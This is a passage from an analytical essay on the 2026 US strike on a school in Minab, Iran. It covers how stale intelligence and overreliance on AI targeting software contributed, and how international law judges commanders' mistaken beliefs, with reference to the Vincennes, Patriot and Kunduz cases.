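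In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (April 2026), Crootof argued that the problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. Earlier US policy had tried to prevent this kind of mistake. A study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan had attributed half of all civilian harm incidents to misidentification, and the Pentagon later hired about 166 people to work on reducing civilian harm. Under Hegseth, it eliminated those positions. However, Crootof also warned that AI can spread bad data faster and make people more confident in it.

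Bloomberg's September 2026 report gave AI a larger share of the blame. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of the story in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, lists three causes found by the Pentagon's internal investigation: outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts and says that Bloomberg's information came from officials involved in the unreleased review. Erfan's headline mentions only AI, although the reported findings include it as one of several causes.

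"Overreliance on AI" could mean several things here. Staff might have assumed that the software had checked the age of each record when it had not. They might have approved targets faster because Maven presented them in a finished form. Or their superiors might have removed analysts, expecting the software to do the work. The first problem calls for better training, the second for a different screen or more time, and the third for more staff. Records of who opened the file on the building, what the screen showed and how long the review took could help show which of these happened.

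Woodcock and Dorsey had already suggested in July how the competing explanations might be reconciled. They argue that AI, whether or not it created the bad intelligence, turned it into strikes faster and on a larger scale and left fewer chances to notice mistakes. A slower process has pauses in which staff can ask how old a photograph is. Woodcock and Dorsey call this "friction" and think armed forces are wrong to treat it as inefficiency.

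This is the most convincing account of the general danger, but it is harder to prove for Minab. The record was wrong before anyone used Maven, and several earlier reviews had missed the mistake without wartime time pressure. A slower campaign might also have hit the school. To show that speed made errors more common, researchers would need to compare how many civilian sites were hit per 1,000 targets in this campaign and in earlier ones.

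No such count is available. If the one known school were the only error among 13,000 targets, the error rate would be below 0.01 per cent, but there may have been many more. The White House said that all the targets were legitimate, while *The New York Times* and other news media reported damage to civilian facilities. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

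Disagreements about a machine's role can also last for decades. Crootof writes that in 1988 the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* marked the Iranian airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to the system, while the West Point researchers give the reverse account. This is a reason to be careful about drawing lessons from Minab until the evidence is public.

### Which checks would have caught the error

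The duty to verify a target applied at every stage, and several different people could have found the school.

| Check | Who could have made it | What it could have revealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare a recent satellite image with an old one | Imagery analysts, or the reviewers in the last two days | New walls, a separate entrance and murals |
| Search public maps and business listings | Anyone on the targeting staff with internet access | A school inside the compound |
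| Search other intelligence tools for notes on the site | The DIA | The analyst's note from 2019 |
| Hold back any record that is overdue for review | The DIA, or Central Command on receiving the list | How old the evidence for this building was |
| Ask for formal target vetting | Central Command | Weaknesses in the intelligence behind the target |
| Update the no-strike list | The Pentagon's civilian protection office | A protected site next to the base |

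Comparing satellite images was probably the best check, because it would have worked even if nobody had known about the note or thought to look for a school. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who noticed anything odd would normally have asked for a closer comparison by computer vision software, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Reviewers who saw only the old image had little reason to ask.

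This also explains how the building could pass several reviews, if each reviewer used the same database entry and old photograph. Checking a current image once would have helped more than reviewing the file another five times.

The Decoder reports that formal vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional in US doctrine. It is not known whether Central Command asked for it. An unnamed former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Shanahan said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

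A commander approving 1,000 targets could not have examined every photograph, but could have asked for the date of the latest evidence that each building was in military use. Staff could then have reviewed the targets with the oldest evidence first. If the evidence for 100 targets was more than five years old, spending an hour on each of them would have taken 100 hours, less than a third of the time needed to spend 20 minutes on every target.

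Some of this work could be automated. Targeting experts who spoke to the *Los Angeles Times* hope that software will compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. Such a check would produce false alarms, since a map may show a school that closed years ago. But if it flagged 50 of the 1,000 targets, reviewing them for 20 minutes each would take only about 17 hours. Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

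A correct record would have mattered even for strikes on the rest of the base, because planners who knew that hundreds of children were next door in the morning could have attacked at night or on a day when the school was closed. A better casualty forecast would not have helped, since it would have counted the children as military personnel.

### What an explanation would have added

Suppose Maven had given the building a high score, with an explanation that faithfully reported the software's reasons. It might have listed three: the target database described the building as a naval facility, the building stood in a Revolutionary Guard compound, and other military buildings were nearby. The second and third were true. A commander who read this explanation would probably have been more confident about the strike.

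The fault lay in the model's input, so its calculation could have been sound. An engineer who traced every connection in the network would have found that the program weighed the database entry correctly, but not that the entry was false. Finding that out required looking at the building or at a source that did not depend on the database.

It might still have helped if the software had shown that the building would not have been on the list without the database entry. The staff would then have known that the whole case depended on a single record. Seeing the dates of that record and the image side by side would have given them a clear reason to check. An ordinary spreadsheet can display those dates, so this does not require anyone to understand a neural network.

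A language model's written summary would have been limited by what the target file contained. If the 2019 note was in a separate tool, a model could have summarised the file accurately without mentioning a school. A model that could search the other tool or the internet might have found the school, as Albergotti suggests, but that benefit would have come from wider access to information, which would not have made the model any less opaque.

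A performance record could have failed in the same way. If testers had scored a nomination tool against the target database, they would have counted the school as a correct answer.

### Legal assessments and the unpublished inquiry

In March, without waiting for the Pentagon, Human Rights Watch concluded in *Iran* (2026) that, based on the reported findings, the attack violated the laws of war and was not a "blameless mistake", because the United States had clearly not taken all feasible precautions. It called on investigators to find out what those responsible knew or should have known about the school. An individual who commits a serious violation deliberately or recklessly can be guilty of a war crime, and a state that breaks the laws of war owes reparation even if nobody is prosecuted.

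Woodcock and Dorsey go further in saying that using information known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard for civilians, not a genuine accident. This depends heavily on who knew. If the former DIA analyst's testimony is accurate, the agency's leaders knew that many records were outdated, but the officers who approved the strike may not have known.

Crootof is less optimistic that the law can help the victims. If nobody acted wilfully, nobody should be criminally liable, and neither international nor US law provides a remedy for accidental harm to civilians. Crootof therefore wants a separate way to compensate them, which would also give armed forces a reason to prevent accidents.

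The Pentagon has the evidence to settle many of these points. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says that the Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. In July, Democratic senators asked for the investigation's findings within a week. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had ruled out publication before the elections on 3 November. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. After the Kabul strike of August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

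Courts may eventually obtain some of the evidence. *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that the Iranian government has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. The judges would need to know whether the 2019 note ever left the tool in which the analyst wrote it. If it did not, that would weaken the case against the officers who approved the target, but not the case against the institutions that left their databases unconnected.

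## When misunderstanding the tool makes the decision unreasonable

The officers who approved the target at Minab may have believed that someone had recently checked it. Being wrong about that matters far more to whether an attack is lawful than being unable to explain how Maven works.

### Not knowing and being wrong

A commander who cannot say how a neural network turns a picture into a score does not necessarily believe anything false. He or she can still form a sound estimate from the tool's performance record and from what the staff have seen. A false belief about the output is more dangerous, because it goes straight into the estimate. A commander might be wrong about:

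- what a score means, such as reading 87 per cent as the chance that the building is a command post;
- where the tool was tested, such as assuming that a record from open desert applies in a dense city;
- how fresh the data are, such as taking the date on a nomination for the date of the evidence behind it;
- who else has checked, such as assuming that a drone crew has looked at the building when nobody has.

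Nobody needs a technical education to correct these mistakes. A sentence in a briefing would usually be enough.

Beliefs about how the tool works matter only if they change what the commander expects from it. Suppose the commander wrongly thinks the tool compares each building with a library of photographs. If the commander's estimate of the tool's reliability is based on its record, this error doesn't affect the estimate. But a commander who wrongly thinks the tool gives a building a lower priority when children are nearby may skip a check that would have found them.

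An officer can also act on a false belief without ever having thought about it. An officer who never asks how old the population data are will use the forecast as if the data were current.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

International law has no separate body of rules on mistakes in war. In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) draw on the lawyer Marko Milanovic's distinction between reasonable and unreasonable honest mistakes. An honest and reasonable mistake does not seem to break the law of armed conflict if the attacker followed the rules on precautions. An honest but unreasonable mistake does, because the attacker has almost inevitably failed to take some feasible step to verify the target.

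Milanovic's examples are two NATO strikes from 1999. The pilot who bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, did not know a train was about to cross it. The crew that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade honestly believed it was a Yugoslav supply office. Milanovic thinks this second mistake was probably unreasonable, since there were plenty of feasible ways to avoid it.

A mistake that is reasonable at first can become unreasonable when new information arrives. In the bridge case, the first bomb struck the train but did not destroy the bridge, so the pilot attacked again and struck the train a second time. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor could not agree on whether the second attack was reckless.

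Some scholars think even a reasonable mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilians, because the treaty states that rule in objective terms. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds modest support for the view that a reasonable mistake does not break it. In 2005, for example, a claims commission did not hold Eritrea liable for shelling that destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully.

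Pacholska also argues that it makes no legal difference whether false information came from software or from a person. In a hypothetical example, a base's defence system flags a group of people approaching after dark with machetes. They are villagers fleeing an attack, but human sentries look at the group and confirm that it seems hostile, and the commander orders the system to fire. Pacholska sees no breach if no other check was feasible, because the commander met the duty to verify.

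This example gives only limited support for relying on opaque tools, because the sentries made their own observations. If they had only read the system's label off a screen, the commander would have had one source instead of two.

Whether a commander breached the rules on attack also depends on what the commander should have known. Under the Galić test, not having read the file is no excuse, but a commander is not expected to know everything on the armed force's computers. A warning on the first page of the tool's manual is reasonably available, while an analyst's note in an unconnected program probably is not, unless something gives the commander a reason to ask for it.

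### From a lawful mistake to a war crime

A commander's false belief about a tool can have four legal results. The mildest is a **lawful mistake**, in which the commander took the feasible precautions and had good grounds for the belief.

A **breach of precautions** occurs when the commander, or someone else who planned the attack, leaves out a feasible precaution. This is a breach even if nobody dies or the building attacked turns out to be a command post. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo says that targeting platforms can flag the age of their data and prompt further checks. She thinks failing to set them up properly would itself be a breach.

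A **disproportionate attack** is one that a reasonable commander would have expected to cause excessive harm. The commander's false belief about the tool matters here if correcting it would raise the expected deaths, or lower the expected advantage, by enough to make the expected harm excessive.

A crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The Protocol's rule omits "clearly", so some attacks can be disproportionate without being criminal under the statute. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* adds that the attacker must personally have judged that the harm would be clearly excessive. Its general rule does not require this for other terms that involve a value judgement, such as "inhumane".

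Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. A person must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates this mental element. Hathaway and Khan conclude that an honest belief is a defence at the ICC even if it was unreasonable. A commander who sincerely expected four deaths would therefore lack the required knowledge if the attack killed 60.

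The ICC allows judges to infer from the circumstances what a commander knew, so they do not have to accept the commander's own account. A commander who had opened a message reporting 60 people sheltering next door would struggle to show that they sincerely believed a forecast of four.

Hathaway and Khan argue that the standard is lower outside the ICC. The ICRC and the Yugoslavia tribunal have accepted that recklessness, but not ordinary negligence, is enough for some war crimes. Other scholars treat the Rome Statute's standard as the general one. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should have noticed the risk but did not. So a commander who suspects that a score is meaningless and attacks anyway may be reckless, while one who misreads the manual in good faith is at most negligent. Bo notes that failing to take precautions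 is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

In practice, armed forces rarely treat mistakes as crimes. In 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but found no war crime, because none of them had known the building was a hospital. Hathaway and Khan know of no case in which a US service member was held criminally responsible for such a mistake in the country's counterterrorism campaigns.

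Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders can be responsible for crimes they "should have known" forces under their control were committing. This could apply to a colonel who should have known that analysts were deliberately passing off homes as command posts. The rule is hard to apply to software because a program cannot form intent and so commits no crime for the colonel to prevent. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt the doctrine by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates".

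### The responsibility of the state

A state can be responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty of anything, and even if the forces exceeded their orders. Pacholska notes that their state of mind is in principle irrelevant. But the state is responsible only if its forces' conduct breached the law. If a reasonable mistake is not a breach, the state owes the victims nothing in law, although it may choose to pay them.

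Pacholska stresses that this gap comes from the law of armed conflict, not from AI. It may also be smaller than it looks, because the planners of an attack must take precautions too. A commander may reasonably trust a target record that the staff who planned the attack had good reason to doubt. The commander's mistake is then lawful, but the state may still be in breach because the planners failed to take the required precautions.

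The Geneva Conventions also oblige states to "respect and to ensure respect" for their rules. Hathaway and Khan think this can require a state to prevent repeated violations even if no individual acted recklessly. A state owes reparation for a breach, including compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong.

Pacholska leaves open whether false intelligence from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error. "Malfunction" is a poor description of wrong outputs that fall within a tool's known error rate. If testers found that 5 per cent of its flags were wrong, and 5 per cent are wrong in use, the tool is working as expected. A state might still want to call every wrong output a malfunction, because lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from technical errors as a breach.

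### A test for false beliefs

No treaty sets out a test for mistakes about a tool, but the arguments in these sources suggest four questions:

1. Was the false belief material? It must have affected the judgement that the target was lawful, or the estimate of civilian damage or military advantage.
2. Would a reasonable commander with the same information have shared it?
3. Could a feasible check have corrected it in time?
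4. Would the decision stand without it?

If the commander's mistaken belief about the tool was not material, it can be ignored. If it was material but reasonable, and no feasible check would have corrected it, the commander made a lawful mistake. If a feasible check would have corrected it, the commander has probably breached the duty to take precautions, even if the belief was natural. If the decision also could not be justified without the belief, the attack itself was probably unlawful. Whether it was also a crime depends on what the commander actually knew.

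To answer the last of the four questions, investigators should replace the commander's false belief with what the commander could have learned before the strike. If the commander misread a score of 87, the correction might be that the score meant a chance of about two in three. It would not be that the building was an apartment block, because that became known only after the strike.

### Six invented commanders

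Each of these commanders is considering the strike on the supposed command post to protect the river crossing. Unless stated otherwise, a drone crew has confirmed the target, so the staff are 95 per cent confident and the expected number of deaths is 8.2.

**Commander A** thinks the network works by matching photographs. **Commander B** has only the tool's flag to go on. Such flags are right 65 per cent of the time, but B reads the score as an 87 per cent chance. The tool's one-page guide warns against this reading, and B has two days to send a drone. **Commander C** has ten minutes to decide. According to a log, a drone crew has confirmed the building, but the crew was watching the one next door because a clerk had mistyped a coordinate.

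Commander D believes the population data are current, although the screen shows that they are a month old and a patrol has reported new families in the district. Commander E believes the same, but in E's case the patrol has reported that the school beside the target is now a crowded shelter. Both have several hours before the attack.

| Commander | Material? | Reasonable? | Correctable in time? | Would the decision stand? | Likely result |
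| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | No | Does not matter | Does not matter | Yes | Lawful |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No, not without a check | Breach of precautions, and an unlawful attack |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps not | Lawful mistake |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | Arguably | Breach of precautions |
| E | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not | Breach of precautions and a disproportionate attack |

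B's mistake roughly halves the apparent danger, from 24.6 expected deaths at 65 per cent confidence to 12.6 at 87 per cent. Even before any weighing, B's decision is unreasonable, because a one in three chance of hitting people's homes is too high when B has two days to look.

D and E differ only in what they would have learned from the patrol report. For D, correcting the forecast raises the expected deaths from 8.2 to 12.6. Four of the ten invented officers in the earlier example would still accept that number, so it is hard to call the attack clearly unreasonable. For E, the figure rises to about 41, which only one of the ten would accept. Neither D nor E would be guilty at the ICC if they sincerely believed the uncorrected forecast.

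**Commander F** has read the report about the shelter and realises that the harm would be clearly excessive. F runs the forecast on the old data anyway, so that the file will show four deaths. The four questions do not apply, because F has not misunderstood anything. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers this kind of case.

A commander who tells the staff not to mention the age of the data is harder to classify. The ICC might acquit that commander for lack of knowledge, but prosecutors would have a much stronger case in a court that accepts recklessness.

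Misplaced distrust can also make a decision unreasonable. If a tool's warnings about civilians are usually right, and a commander dismisses one believing they are usually wrong, the same questions apply.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after a crew member picked up a military identification signal and announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. Accounts disagree about whether the ship's Aegis system identified the airliner correctly, and the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) matches neither version exactly. In an endorsement of the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the sensor data were accurate, but that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft.

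The airliner was not sending that signal. The operator had pointed the receiver at the area around the airfield, and the receiver did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it may have picked up a different plane. If so, the crew was wrong about what their equipment was measuring, much as a commander might be wrong about what a score means.

The crew also told the captain that the aircraft was descending, when it was climbing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the officer who led the investigation thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

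Crowe considered each error separately and found that none was likely to have been decisive. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have treated it the same way. The report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The captain had less than five minutes, was fighting Iranian boats at the same time and had to rely on the crew.

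The captain could hardly have checked each reading himself in the time he had, and in that respect the mistake may well have been reasonable. But the errors should be corrected together. An aircraft that was climbing inside a civilian air corridor and sending no military signal would have looked much less like an attacker than Crowe's separate answers suggest. The label "assumed hostile" also contributed a lot to the mistake, because it turned missing information into a reason to shoot.

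Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm important reports, and suggested considering a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Both measures would have made the mistake easier to correct in time.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew, who believed they were under attack, had about a minute to act.

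The rules that protect civilians do not cover an attacker's own side, so these cases are useful only for thinking about blame. The false belief was plainly material, because the crew would have had no reason to fire without it. But the crew had almost no time to question the system's output, while the system's designers and testers had years to find such weaknesses and warn the crews.

The second shootdown is harder to excuse than the first, because once a force knows that a tool has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile, everyone who relies on the tool has a reason to doubt its next classification. The crews have to be warned, and a commander who doesn't warn them makes a different mistake from a crew that trusts a wrong classification.

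### The Kunduz tankers, 2009

On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank near Kunduz. The fighters enlisted villagers to siphon off fuel. The ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reproduces the findings about what followed. A German colonel watched the scene on aerial video and relied on an informant who said that only insurgents were there. At 1.49 a.m., on the colonel's orders, two American aircraft bombed the tankers. Estimates range from about 50 people killed or injured to more than 100 killed. The dead included Abdul Hanan's sons, aged 12 and eight.

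The informant resembled an opaque tool in some ways. The colonel could not see what the informant saw and received the answers through a captain and an interpreter. Germany's federal prosecutor thought it was reasonable to trust the informant's answers. The informant had been reliable a few days earlier, repeated the claim in at least seven calls, and gave a description that matched the video. It was also the middle of the night, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away.

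Some of this evidence was weaker than it appears. The seven calls were all to one informant, so they count as one source. The video was the only independent check. It showed tankers and a crowd, but it could not be used to establish who was in the crowd, which mattered most, because fighters and civilians dressed alike.

The prosecutor also found that there was no way to learn more in time. That is debatable, since the tankers were stuck and the pilots had suggested flying low over the crowd to disperse it, but the colonel refused. The prosecutor reasoned that a warning could have defeated the lawful aim of killing the fighters.

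The prosecutor said that even if the colonel had not held the false belief and had expected several dozen civilian deaths, those deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. That is a very permissive view of proportionality. The simpler reason the criminal case failed is that the colonel had not expected any civilian deaths and German law required direct intent.

Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Germany's investigation. In February 2021, the court found the investigation adequate. Its judgment, *Case of Hanan v. Germany*, therefore does not establish that the colonel was right to trust the informant. In *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights called the outcome disappointing but welcomed the finding that Germany had been obliged to investigate.

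### Where the fault lies

Some lawyers would fault the choice to use a tool that nobody understands. Scharf and Bazzy propose holding people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. A commander who knows that a tool is opaque and has seen no tests of it is consciously risking other people's lives.

The argument that using an opaque tool makes unlawful outcomes more likely is hard to assess without deciding what to compare the tool with. Suppose analysts working alone wrongly identify ten buildings in 100, and the same analysts wrongly identify five when they use the tool. Using it makes unlawful outcomes less likely, even though nobody can explain its output. The argument is convincing for a tool with no relevant record, but much weaker for one that has been tested in conditions similar to those in which it will be used.

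Pacholska's approach rightly does not require a commander who has properly verified the target to understand how the software works. But a commander needs to know quite a lot about a tool to tell whether a check is independent of it, as the Kunduz video shows.

Others blame the institution. Devitt (2022) argues that a misinformed person is morally blameworthy only if they kept themselves from being properly informed, and warns that armed forces may put good people in impossible positions and then punish them for the result. Hathaway and Khan doubt that prosecuting more individuals would reduce errors that come from faulty systems, and would put more weight on the state's duty to correct those systems.

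This explanation fits the Patriot crews well, but not Commander B, who had a one-page guide and two days. Both explanations could also be true, since B's headquarters may have failed to train B and B may still have been careless. Perhaps the fairest rule is to judge most strictly whoever could have corrected the false belief most easily.

### Whether common reliance lowers the standard

Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if fast, automated targeting becomes normal, lawyers may start to judge a commander against other commanders who work the same way. A 20-second check would then seem feasible and reasonable because nobody does more. More civilian deaths would count as reasonable mistakes, even though the tools had created the conditions for them.

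This prediction is plausible because the standard of reasonableness depends on context. Corn argues in *Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities* that what is reasonable in a planned attack differs from what is reasonable in a decentralised battle, where junior officers must decide quickly. A defence lawyer could easily describe a campaign with 1,000 targets a day as another context with its own standard.

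But common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable. The Protocol requires what is feasible, and a check can still be feasible when other officers have stopped making it. A headquarters that plans 1,000 strikes for the first day has created its own time pressure, and Human Rights Watch does not accept self-created time pressure as an excuse.

Software can also raise the standard for what a commander should know. Before a tool could display the date of every image, a commander might reasonably not have known that a photograph was ten years old. If the date is now on the screen or one click away, the commander should know it, even though the same software encourages people to check less.

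### Judging after the outcome is known

Anyone who applies these tests after a strike knows how it ended. This can lead to outcome bias, the tendency to call a decision wrong or unlawful because it turned out badly, or acceptable because it turned out well. *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) examines both how soldiers make decisions under uncertainty and how others later evaluate those decisions. Levy says in Pursuit's *How do you judge tough military decisions?* that separating a decision from its result is easier in theory than in practice.

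Suppose 100 commanders each attack a building after careful checks that leave them 95 per cent confident. Five hit apartment blocks. A reviewer who judges by results will condemn those five and clear the other 95, although all 100 made the same decision. If 100 careless commanders attack on flags that are right 65 per cent of the time, the same reviewer will clear 65 of them. Corn objects that judging by results punishes commanders whose honest efforts fail and rewards those who ignore their duties and are lucky.

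An opaque tool probably makes hindsight bias worse. When people review a disaster, the manual's warning about dense cities seems conspicuous and the score of 87 seems obviously misleading, but they would probably not have read the manual if the operation had succeeded.

An armed force could reduce the bias by giving reviewers the file as it stood before the attack and asking for their judgement before telling them the result. It could also have them review strikes that harmed nobody, since most of the lucky mistakes will be among those. The results are still useful because they show how often the tool is wrong. A commander who hears of five bad strikes involving the same tool has evidence of its error rate that the first commander could not have had.
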